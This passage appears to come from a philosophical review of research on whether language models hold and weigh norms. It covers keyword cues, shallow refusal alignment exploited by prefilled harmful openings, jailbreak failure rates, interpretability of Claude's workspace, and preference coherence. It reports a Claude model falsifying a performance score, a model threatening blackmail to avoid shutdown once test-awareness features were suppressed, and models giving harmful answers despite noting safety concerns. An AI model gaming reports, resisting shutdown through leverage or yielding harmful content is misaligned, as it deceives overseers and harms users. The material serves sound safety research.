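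| Model | Everyday statements | Everyday, with keyword | Duties | Duties, with keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% | 23% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2% | 88% | 39% | 97% |

People also respond to these words, which is reasonable because speakers use them to state obligations. People and GPT-4o rated how clearly everyday statements expressed an obligation, on a scale from 0 to 5. Adding a keyword raised the average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 for people and from 0.10 to 4.90 for GPT-4o. Among the keywords, "must" had the largest effect on the everyday statements and "have to" the smallest.

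Part of the effect may come from how the question was worded. To a linguist, "You must take an umbrella" can be a deontic sentence even if nobody has a duty to take one. "Must not" also made models answer yes, which is arguably correct because a sentence with "must not" states a prohibition, though Park and colleagues treat it as a further sign of bias. The effect remained when models were asked whether the sentence was an obligation. When they were asked whether it required compliance in all cases, the effect disappeared for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and one other model, which then said no to nearly all the everyday statements, with or without a keyword. The remaining models still said yes more often when a keyword was present.

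Without keywords, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B told duties from everyday statements almost perfectly, so in these models the keyword overrode a distinction they could already draw. Park and colleagues helped to restore it by showing the models four labelled statements, chosen so that the keyword did not give the answer away. On average, models had mistaken 88% of everyday statements with a keyword for obligations. This fell to 41% with the examples, and to 28% when the models also had to explain their reasoning. They still recognised about 95% of the duties. Asking for reasoning without examples was less reliable, because models sometimes cited the word "must" as their reason.

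The keywords also mattered less when a model had to apply an obligation. In 110 scenarios, circumstances prevented a person from fulfilling an obligation, and the models had to say whether she still had to comply. Adding a keyword changed the answers little and in no consistent direction. Park and colleagues therefore show that models label obligations by a surface cue unless something prompts them to do better, but not that they lack any other grasp of obligation. They studied only the models' answers, so the activations may separate duties from umbrellas even when the answers do not.

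### The opening words of a reply

Whether a model refuses can depend on the opening words of its reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, which began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Given the same instructions, the base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma 7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

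A text that opens as a refusal usually continues as one, and base models learn this from pre-training. Safety training can therefore seem to succeed by changing only the opening. Let x be a request and h a harmful reply whose opening token is h₁. The probability of the whole reply is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose training lowers the probability of the opening token h₁ from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of a harmful continuation after h₁ at 0.9. The probability of the whole harmful reply drops from 0.45 to 0.0009, but a reply that begins with h₁ will still continue harmfully nine times out of ten. Qi and colleagues found signs of this pattern in Llama and Gemma. In harmful replies, the per-token divergence between the safety-trained and base versions was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

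They trace this to the training data. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then stop halfway, so the demonstrations contain no examples of this. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that always opens with a refusal produces no harmful continuations to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds a more general explanation. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive a training signal from many terms of the loss. On this account, demonstrations, RLHF and DPO all concentrate their effects near the start of a reply.

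Later work has made the effect deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 examples in which a reply begins badly and then turns into a refusal. When a reply already contained 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the original model continued with harmful content 42% to 57% of the time, and the retrained one 3% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. In their tests, after 500 harmful tokens, a Gemma 2 9B model with this kind of training refused 47% to 61% of the time, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version.

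*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens in three models about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. Most of the change from training occurs in the assessment and around the decision, and it fades once the reply is under way. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became more or less safe in line with the new decision.

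These experiments suggest that early safety training was shallow because of what developers rewarded, not because of a limit on what a network can learn. It is harder to tell whether the deeper training produces something more like a norm. A model that corrected itself would come closer to having one, but Qi and colleagues' examples switch to a refusal mid-sentence, in text no person would write, so the model may just have learned a second habit. It would help to know whether the model also retracts what it has already written, and whether it continues harmless answers that have alarming openings.

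### Millière's argument from conflicting norms

A model could refuse reliably, and on the basis of real harm, and still be shallow in the sense that concerns Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. His argument has four steps:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and some requests set these norms against one another.
2. Resolving such a conflict rationally requires deliberation about which norm matters more in the circumstances.
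3. Training on preferences reinforces particular responses to particular kinds of prompt, without producing a capacity to deliberate.
4. So when norms conflict, the model follows whichever disposition the wording of the prompt activates most strongly.

Millière has in mind familiar conflicts, such as that of someone who has promised to meet a friend but can prevent an accident by staying where she is. She has a reason to keep the promise and a stronger one to prevent the accident, so all things considered she should stay. Millière grants that people often respond to such conflicts by intuition, especially when they are tired or rushed, and that manipulators exploit this. But people can also stop and think. An employee whose colleague urgently wants access to a restricted system can consider what would happen if she refused, whether she could help in another way, and what the organisation's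 policy is.

Millière sets out four things that normative deliberation requires at a minimum:

- *Detection*: reliably noticing that norms conflict, even in unfamiliar situations.
- *Assessment*: judging how relevant and how strong each norm is, given how immediate, severe and widespread the consequences would be.
- *Resolution*: settling the conflict in a principled way by explicitly weighing the considerations.
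- *Consistency*: acting in line with the conclusion.

Together these are a demanding test of organisation, because they concern what a system does with several norms at once. They are also why Millière thinks it isn't enough for developers to train a model to resist each manipulation after it appears. A model trained to decline a request about bombs may also decline one about missiles, but he argues that this kind of learning does not generalise to conflicts unlike those in the training data.

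Even reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can still produce harmful content. Millière tested DeepSeek R1, released in early 2025. It sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. In another case, it set out the dangerous information in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on one benchmark, but still failed 28% of the time against the most effective techniques. Millière concludes that skill in mathematics and logic does not automatically bring an ability to weigh norms.

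Millière's examples show that R1's written reasoning did not control its conduct on those occasions. They are a handful of selected cases, so they cannot show how often it does, and a capacity may exist without working every time. Millière himself explains human failures this way. When faced with the objection that people fall for manipulation too, he says that their deliberation was not engaged or that pressure interfered with it. A defender could say the same of R1. Millière would reply that software does not get tired or rushed, so its failures need a different explanation, and that well-trained officials resist manipulation far better than models do.

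Millière considers two other objections. One is that developers could harden a model's internal representations against misuse without giving it any capacity to deliberate. He answers that these methods depend on harmful content looking much the same inside the network each time, which it does not when a competing norm disguises the harm. He adds that they make models refuse too many harmless requests. Even if he were wrong, the hardened model would be safer without being any better at weighing norms. The other objection is that some attacks would succeed even against a model that deliberated well. He agrees, but thinks attacks that do not exploit conflicts between norms are generally easier to catch by other means.

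The step about training concerns only training on preferences, not all post-training. Millière discusses OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to refer to written safety policies in its reasoning, then undergoes reinforcement learning with rewards from a judge that has access to the policies. With this training, o1 blocked more harmful requests and rejected fewer legitimate ones. He calls the method promising but doesn't think it has solved the problem. If it works even partly, post-training can teach something like deliberation, and the shallowness he describes is specific to one way of training models.

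### Norms that a model can put into words

Reading a model's written reasoning is a poor way to find out whether norms take part in its deliberation, since the reasoning may not be what determines the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models from July 2026, looks inside the network instead. The researchers searched for representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. For each layer they computed

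J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h is an activation at that layer, and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h changes h_final, and E averages this over many tokens and 1,000 prompts. Combining J with the network's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. A strong activation along the direction for "spider" means the model is disposed to say "spider" at some point. Averaging over prompts separates a general disposition to say the word from effects specific to one text.

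The researchers call the set of these representations the J-space. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, only a few dozen concepts are active in it at once, and it makes up under 10% of the network's activity. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" becomes active although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When researchers suppress the J-space, Claude still speaks fluently and recalls simple facts, but it can do almost no multi-step reasoning. Researchers can therefore roughly separate what a model can reason with from what it does automatically, and ask which of the two includes its norms.

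Some judgements relevant to norms are part of the model's reasoning. When a user mentions in passing that she has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, an overdose, "unsafe" and "dangerous" become active in the post-trained model before it has finished reading her message. When the dose is 1,000 mg, the active words include "safe". The base model shows neither reaction at that point. But an available judgement doesn't always guide conduct. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score, and "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false values.

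A further experiment bears on Millière's requirements of detection and consistency. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became strongly active, far more than in the base model, but Claude still argued for the supplied option in 88% of cases. When the supplied opening contained a factual error or a wrong judgment about what someone else would prefer, Claude defended the mistake only 3% of the time. Claude therefore seems to register a conflict with its own preferences without acting on it. This may not be a failure, since a person asked to argue the other side would do the same.

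The most direct evidence that norm words can guide behaviour comes from a training experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers interrupted the model partway through each of about ten thousand tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to base its reflections on Anthropic's written principles. They did not train its conduct in the tasks. They then tested it without asking for reflection, and another language model scored its dishonesty from 0 to 1. In one test, the assistant had invented a software bug earlier in the transcript, and Haiku had to write a progress report. In the other, Haiku's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user.

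| Test | Original model | Original, norm words removed | After reflection training | After training, norm words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-space before Haiku wrote anything. Removing the representations of these and similar words undid most of the improvement on the invented bug and about half on the hidden order. So a model can reason with norm features, and they can make it more honest when nobody mentions honesty.

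The original model's scores are less helpful to defenders. Removing the norm words did not change its score on the invented bug, so whatever honesty it already had there came from something else, perhaps habits outside the J-space. Removing them did make it more dishonest on the hidden order, which suggests that some norm words were already influencing its behavior there. The researchers chose the words from those whose activity had increased most after training, so they may have missed others that the original model relied on. Anthropic was also studying its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the study's findings on an open model.

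Another result suggests that good conduct can depend on a surface cue even when a model is reasoning. In a contrived scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, and representations of the words "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read. When researchers suppressed the representations connected with being tested, it sometimes threatened blackmail, so some of its restraint had depended on signs that the situation was not real.

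None of these experiments shows how a model ranks its norms. The method produces a list of active words, and the researchers acknowledge that such a list does not show how the concepts fit together. "Honest" and "helpful" could both be active in a model that puts honesty first, one that puts helpfulness first, or one that has no settled order between them.

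## Whether the features together form a standard a model can be held to

The defenders' last premise is that general, organised features that guide behaviour are the reference point critics ask for. It fails if the features are not organised, or if they are organised but have no authority to make any conduct right or wrong.

### Reasons that change sides

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defended holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that favours something in one situation may count against it in another. If a scarf looks red to someone, she usually has a reason to believe that it is red. But if she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. If Dancy is right, a model can't organise norm-relevant properties simply by giving truth a fixed positive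 weight and harm a fixed negative one, then adding them up.

A statement's truth can also count for or against it, depending on the setting. A witness should tell the truth, but in a party game whose rule is to state only falsehoods, a true statement breaks the rule. Let t be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and let g be 1 in the game and 0 in court.

| | Testimony (g = 0) | Game (g = 1) |
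|---|---|---|
| True (t = 1) | Right | Wrong |
| False (t = 0) | Wrong | Right |

Logicians call this pattern exclusive or, because a statement is right when exactly one of t and g is 1. Suppose a model scored statements by a weighted sum, at + bg + c, and treated positive scores as right. The two right cases require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, and adding these gives a + b + 2c > 0. The two wrong cases require c < 0 and a + b + c < 0, and adding these gives a + b + 2c < 0. These results contradict each other, so no choice of weights works.

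A network can solve the problem with one intermediate step. It first computes m = max(0, t + g − 1), which is 1 only for a true statement in the game. The sum t + g − 2m is then 1 in both right cases and 0 in both wrong ones. Language models have many units that can take such steps. Finding separate directions for truth and for playing a game therefore does not show that a model combines them correctly or that it can't.

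There is some sign that models combine these features. Ying and colleagues' probe trained on all their material could recognise lies even where the user expected falsehoods. Because such a probe only computes a weighted sum, the network had probably combined truth with context before the layer they probed, although this does not show that it used the result.

### Rules and habits in a group

Which rule applies often depends on what the group expects, and newcomers seldom get a written list, so they have to notice what others object to. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can do this. Two background agents, both running GPT-5 nano, discussed exam questions with a newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B. The background agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, and otherwise replied "No response."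 The 48 rules were arbitrary, such as including a dagger symbol or writing "plok" instead of "therefore", so the newcomer could not have learned them in pre-training.

Letting the newcomer remember the last ten debates did not help much, even in a version that used Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a module in which a second model edits the newcomer's message to suit the group. The most successful module imitated the background agents' messages without stating a rule, and it followed the rules about 61% of the time. Its success could depend on details as trivial as which invented word a message had to begin with. With Qwen3 8B as the editor, it followed the rule 62% of the time when the word was "gramblix" but only 1.6% of the time when it was "zorbax".

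In a further experiment, individual background agents also had habits that the group did not enforce. The models that followed the group's rule best also copied these habits most, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. A newcomer who understood the group's norms would adopt the rule and ignore the habits. Some modules wrote down the rule they had inferred, and one description listed a required symbol and three habits as if all four were compulsory.

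The team then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the background agents habits that use many words, such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models did not become more selective. When Gemma 4 31B, otherwise the best editor, did the editing, accuracy and rule-following both dropped by over half.

These models treated what was typical in the group as required, which is a serious weakness in anything that is supposed to learn norms from practice. But the experiment tested them on new norms with very sparse feedback, since "No response." gives no hint of what was wrong with a message. A tactful person can misread etiquette in a foreign country and still be tactful at home. The results are therefore better evidence against a general ability to recognise norms than against the norms a model may already have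 from training.

### Clean mugs and dirty mugs

In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested norms that could have appeared in the models' training data, using requests that are ambiguous unless the listener applies a norm. For example, someone who says "hand me the mug" wants a clean one if she is serving drinks and a dirty one if she is washing up. Whether a mug is the right choice therefore depends on the combination of the task and the mug's cleanliness, which follows the exclusive-or pattern.

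The researchers wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which their intended object won or tied the vote, and generated 9,000 variations by changing the objects and settings. The scenes cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to clear up a hazard before a dirty item. Twelve models answered from the description alone, then with a formal version of the scene in a logic programming language, and then with a list of the norms as well. The table gives four models' accuracy.

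| Model | Description only | With formal version | With formal version and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |

Across all twelve, the list of norms raised average accuracy from about 44% to 71%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models have a weak grasp of unstated norms but can follow norms when someone states them.

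The human answers make the first half of this conclusion doubtful. Even in the 51 scenes that were selected, people chose only the intended object in just half of their responses. In another third, they chose it along with other objects. A model that scores 57% may therefore be responding to requests that really are ambiguous, and the list may have helped partly by showing which reading the researchers intended.

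The second half is better supported. GPT-4.1 was almost perfect across tasks in which dirtiness counts in opposite ways, so at least one model can apply norms under which the same feature is sometimes a reason for a choice and sometimes a reason against it. But the list specified which norms to apply, so the score is not evidence that the model has a settled ranking of its own. These models are also fairly old, and newer ones might need less help.

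### Whether models have a ranking of their own

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that language models do have such a ranking, and that it becomes more coherent in larger models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. To summarise the answers, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that

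P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

fits the observed choices as closely as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one with a probability of Φ(1), or about 0.84.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences. Random choices among three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Some of the values alarmed them, including cases in which a model valued itself above people.

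A consistent ranking of fixed options may not extend to new ones. Someone who would rather her town built a hospital than a park should also choose a better hospital over the same park. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. For each one, they wrote three weaker and three stronger versions, giving a ladder of seven steps, and compared every step with 30 other outcomes. If p₁ to p₇ are the rates at which a model chooses the successive steps over one of those outcomes, a coherent model should satisfy

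p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Written reasoning raised the pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest version of GPT-5.4, from 54.1% to 74.3% for the middle version, and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the largest. These gains give some support to Millière's view that a model needs to deliberate to handle conflicts well. The largest version was less coherent than the middle one, with or without written reasoning.

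The test fails a curve that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 if it dips from 0.50 to 0.48 on the way, but it passes a model that rejects all seven steps every time, because that model's curve is flat. The percentages therefore do not directly measure how coherent a model is. They do show that knowing a model has few cycles among fixed outcomes is not enough to predict how it will choose when an outcome gets better or worse.

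A model's ranking also changes with its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices both without a writing task and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same. But the order of outcomes on the same subject varied a good deal, as did the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another. The median change in these rates was a factor of 2.47, so a rate of 10 to 1 in one task might be about 25 to 1 in another. Rewording the question or changing the randomness of the output had much smaller effects.

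Holists would expect some of this variation, since a good standard should recommend different jokes for a school essay and a Reddit post. But the relative worth of two people's lives does not depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a script, so variation here looks like a failure to separate relevant from irrelevant context. In a related test that ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, so greater capability does not seem to remove the problem.

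A model's choices on a questionnaire may also have little to do with how it behaves. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues relied on stated preferences, and cites a separate study in which the preferences revealed by models' choices were only moderately coherent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers told seven models that success at a task would bring about an outcome they had ranked either high or low. The prospect of a preferred outcome did not reliably improve the models' essays, grant abstracts, incident reports or translations from Chinese. Perhaps the models did not believe the promise, or perhaps a good assistant works equally hard for any outcome.

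A stable broad ordering of preferences remains, though it is less reliable in the details. Even a perfectly stable ordering would be a limited standard, because it would show that a model prefers honesty to flattery but not why, or when that preference should be overridden.

### What a structured model of values requires

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make this thinness their main complaint in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Like Spizzirri, they object that choices alone cannot distinguish a value from an addiction or a response to social pressure. Written principles, by contrast, are too open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them, and it does not relate helpfulness to learning or integrity.

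Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which specify the form of values and norms and how they relate, but leave their content open. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how sentences are built but not what people say with them. A thick model should resist distortion, represent values that people hold collectively, and apply the reasons behind a value to new situations. They also describe four ways to build this structure into a model. The table compares each of these three requirements and four methods with the features that researchers have found.

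| Demand | What the known features provide |
|---|---|
| Resist distortion by fads, pressure and manipulation | Very little. Persona features shift with a few thousand training examples, and persuasive wording can lower the harm score. |
| Represent shared norms and social roles | Roles, in part. Lu and colleagues found directions for characters such as consultant and jester, but Wynn and colleagues' models confused shared rules with individual habits. |
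| Carry reasons into new situations | Some reach without the reasons. Persona features extend from car repair to politics, while harm directions carry over unevenly. |
| Limit what counts as a value, for example to criteria that matter for their own sake | A possible beginning. Words such as "honestly" are active in Claude Haiku before it writes, but nobody has tested whether honesty matters there for its own sake. |
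| Tie each norm to a practice that people accept | An indirect link, through the training text and the raters' choices. |
| Check that a norm serves a basic purpose, such as helping people with different interests to live together | No known feature does this. |
| Show when one value improves on another | No known feature does this. |

Honesty and tact conflict, for example, when a friend asks for an opinion of her bad novel. Respect for the friend might explain why honesty matters more if she is about to quit her job to write, and why tact matters more if she has just printed ten copies for her family. A model could have directions for honesty, tact and respect without any state in which respect settles the conflict between honesty and tact.

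Edelman and colleagues describe one way to record such relations, called the Moral Graph. An AI interviewer asked people what they would pay attention to in a difficult choice, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People who began with a slogan often ended up with a value such as helping her consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one such value to another would become wiser in that situation. In the resulting network, each link gives one value priority over another in a particular context. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its results fair, even if their own value had not won.

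Not every gap in the table should count as a failure of language models. Edelman and colleagues describe representations for people to build, and they acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical. Few people could produce a clear graph of their own values either. Researchers have mostly searched networks for single directions, so they would probably have missed any relations of priority that exist. On present evidence, the known features could be parts of an organised standard, but defenders have not shown that models combine them into one.

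### The independence argument

Suppose researchers did find a network with well-organised features for harm, honesty and much else. Critics could still deny that these features were a standard for judging the model:

1. A judgement that something is harmful answers to a standard only if it can be wrong.
2. If the model's own harm feature is the standard of harm, then whatever it marks as harmful is harmful.
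3. In that case, the feature can never be wrong.
4. So the standard must be something other than the feature.

When persuasive prompts lowered the harm scores in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, we can call this a mistake only if the requests remained harmful regardless of their scores. Similarly, a bathroom scale can read too high only because a person's weight does not depend on the reading.

Adding more features does not avoid the argument. If an organised set of features is the standard, the set as a whole cannot be mistaken, however many checks it contains. The argument does leave room for a weaker standard, since a model's reply can still depart from the model's harm feature. But matching the feature does not make a reply right if the feature is mistaken.

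Defenders therefore need something outside the feature that can make it wrong. They might appeal to what training selected the feature for, to the model's other judgements, or to the human community whose practice the model learned. Each answer depends on what the people who rate training examples contribute.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for these raters, or annotators. As an *extension* of the designers, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers may overrule any judgement they disagree with. As a source of *evidence*, annotators report on something independent of the designers, such as a safe dose or the community's opinion of a joke. As an *authority*, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public, so the designers have a reason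 to comply even when they think the annotators are mistaken.

### What training selected the feature for

Defenders can apply Shea's view that learning can give a behaviour a function. If a harm feature survived training because it picked out requests that raters wanted refused, it goes wrong when it fails to pick out such a request. This reply has the advantage that the feature can misclassify a request, because its history stays the same however it classifies the request now.

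It is harder to say what the history selected. Suppose raters marked many violent requests as harmful but approved polite requests for help with letters that would cheat pensioners, because they missed the fraud. After training, the feature marks such letters as harmless, which is exactly what the raters rewarded.

Whether the feature is wrong about the letters depends on the raters' role. If the raters were standing in for the designers, the feature is wrong provided the designers would have spotted the fraud. If they were providing evidence of harm, the feature is wrong because pensioners lose their savings, but then the standard is the harm itself, and selection only helped the model detect it. If the raters had authority, their approval might make the letters acceptable. Coyne limits this authority by requiring their decision to reflect a reasonable view of harm, and that limit again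 comes from outside the selection process.

Developers have given raters different roles. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension. The same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement, which is closer to evidence. Two models could therefore have similar harm features but be held to different standards, and studying their activations would not reveal the difference.

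Sometimes even the raters are unsure of the role. InstructGPT's instructions asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne notes that an annotator could not easily tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own opinion. If annotators guessed differently, training selected the feature for a mixture of these standards. Where their guesses conflict, there may be no answer to whether the feature is wrong.

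Selection can also favour bad conduct. When researchers trained GPT-4o on harmful car advice, they selected for whatever produced that advice, including the toxic persona. On this reply, the retrained model would malfunction if it gave a safe answer. Defenders can object that its earlier training matters more, but they then need a reason from outside the model's history for preferring one part of it.

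### Coherence with other judgements

The second reply locates the standard inside the model, in its features taken together. If a model marks one fraudulent letter as harmless and ninety similar letters as harmful, we could call the one judgement an error because it conflicts with the rest. People correct themselves in much the same way when they notice that a judgement conflicts with their principles.

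The reply works only if the model's other judgements are stable enough to check a verdict against. Ajayi and colleagues' results suggest that often they are not, and Trhlik and colleagues' results raise the question of which judgements to include. A verdict might fit everything the model says when writing news but conflict with what it says when writing Reddit posts. The character the model plays matters too, since the evil persona's judgements may be as coherent as the assistant's.

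Coherence may still be a sign of truth. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But if all three copy one source, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even though they always agree. A model's judgements come from the same weights and training data, so they probably share many errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges.

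In Coyne's terms, anyone who values coherence for this reason is treating the model's judgements as evidence. Coyne allows for this in discussing Constitutional AI, where a model applies a written principle by drawing on what it learned in pre-training about what the words mean. But the judgements must be evidence about something, and that would be the real standard. Someone who instead claims that coherence makes the judgements right is giving the model authority. That is hard to justify on Coyne's account, because a model is not a representative sample of the public, and designers would have to agree to be bound by its judgements.

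### The community whose practice the model learned

The last reply places the standard in a community that treats some performances as correct and others as incorrect, as Brandom and Leibo and colleagues do. The model learned from that community's text, so its feature is wrong when it departs from the community's practice. A child who learned the word "rude" from her parents can misapply it for the same reason. On this reply, the feature and everything else in the model can be wrong together, which was impossible on the coherence reply.

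This is convincing for some norms. Whether a word is offensive depends on what a community takes offence at, so a feature that doesn't reflect the community's views fails to capture offensiveness. Coyne recommends treating annotators' judgements of offensiveness as evidence of those views, using a sample that reflects them and recording how much people disagree. Agreement between annotators would be the wrong check, since annotators should disagree when their community does.

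Other norms have a different basis. A dangerous dose of a medicine remains dangerous even if most people in a community believe it is safe, and a model that shares their belief is wrong. Coyne therefore treats medical accuracy as a matter of evidence about facts. For the tone of a chatbot, Coyne leans towards extension, because there is no fact to discover and the company has an interest in how its product sounds. For politically controversial questions, Coyne recommends authority, because the public has a claim to be consulted.

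A single harm feature might respond to a toxic dose, an offensive word and a political slur, even though each is judged by a different standard. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness directions for different categories of risk were only moderately similar, so networks may already partly separate them. But these divisions follow the subject of a request, and nothing suggests that they also follow the source of the standard.

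The same training text can also include communities with different norms. For example, moderators may ban a slur that members of a minority use among themselves as a sign of identity. A defender who replies that the majority's practice counts has to defend majority rule, a political principle that the model did not learn from word frequencies. Communities also change their minds, and people who rejected slavery while their neighbours accepted it were not morally mistaken merely because they were outnumbered.

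This reply also constrains how developers train their models. If the community has authority, its representatives must be able to disagree with the designers, which is why Coyne considers authority inconsistent with extension. A company that chooses annotators because they agree with its researchers, and corrects them when they deviate, cannot then present the resulting features as the public's own norms. Coyne warns that such claims can appear to shift responsibility for harmful outputs onto the public, even though the designers made the decisions.
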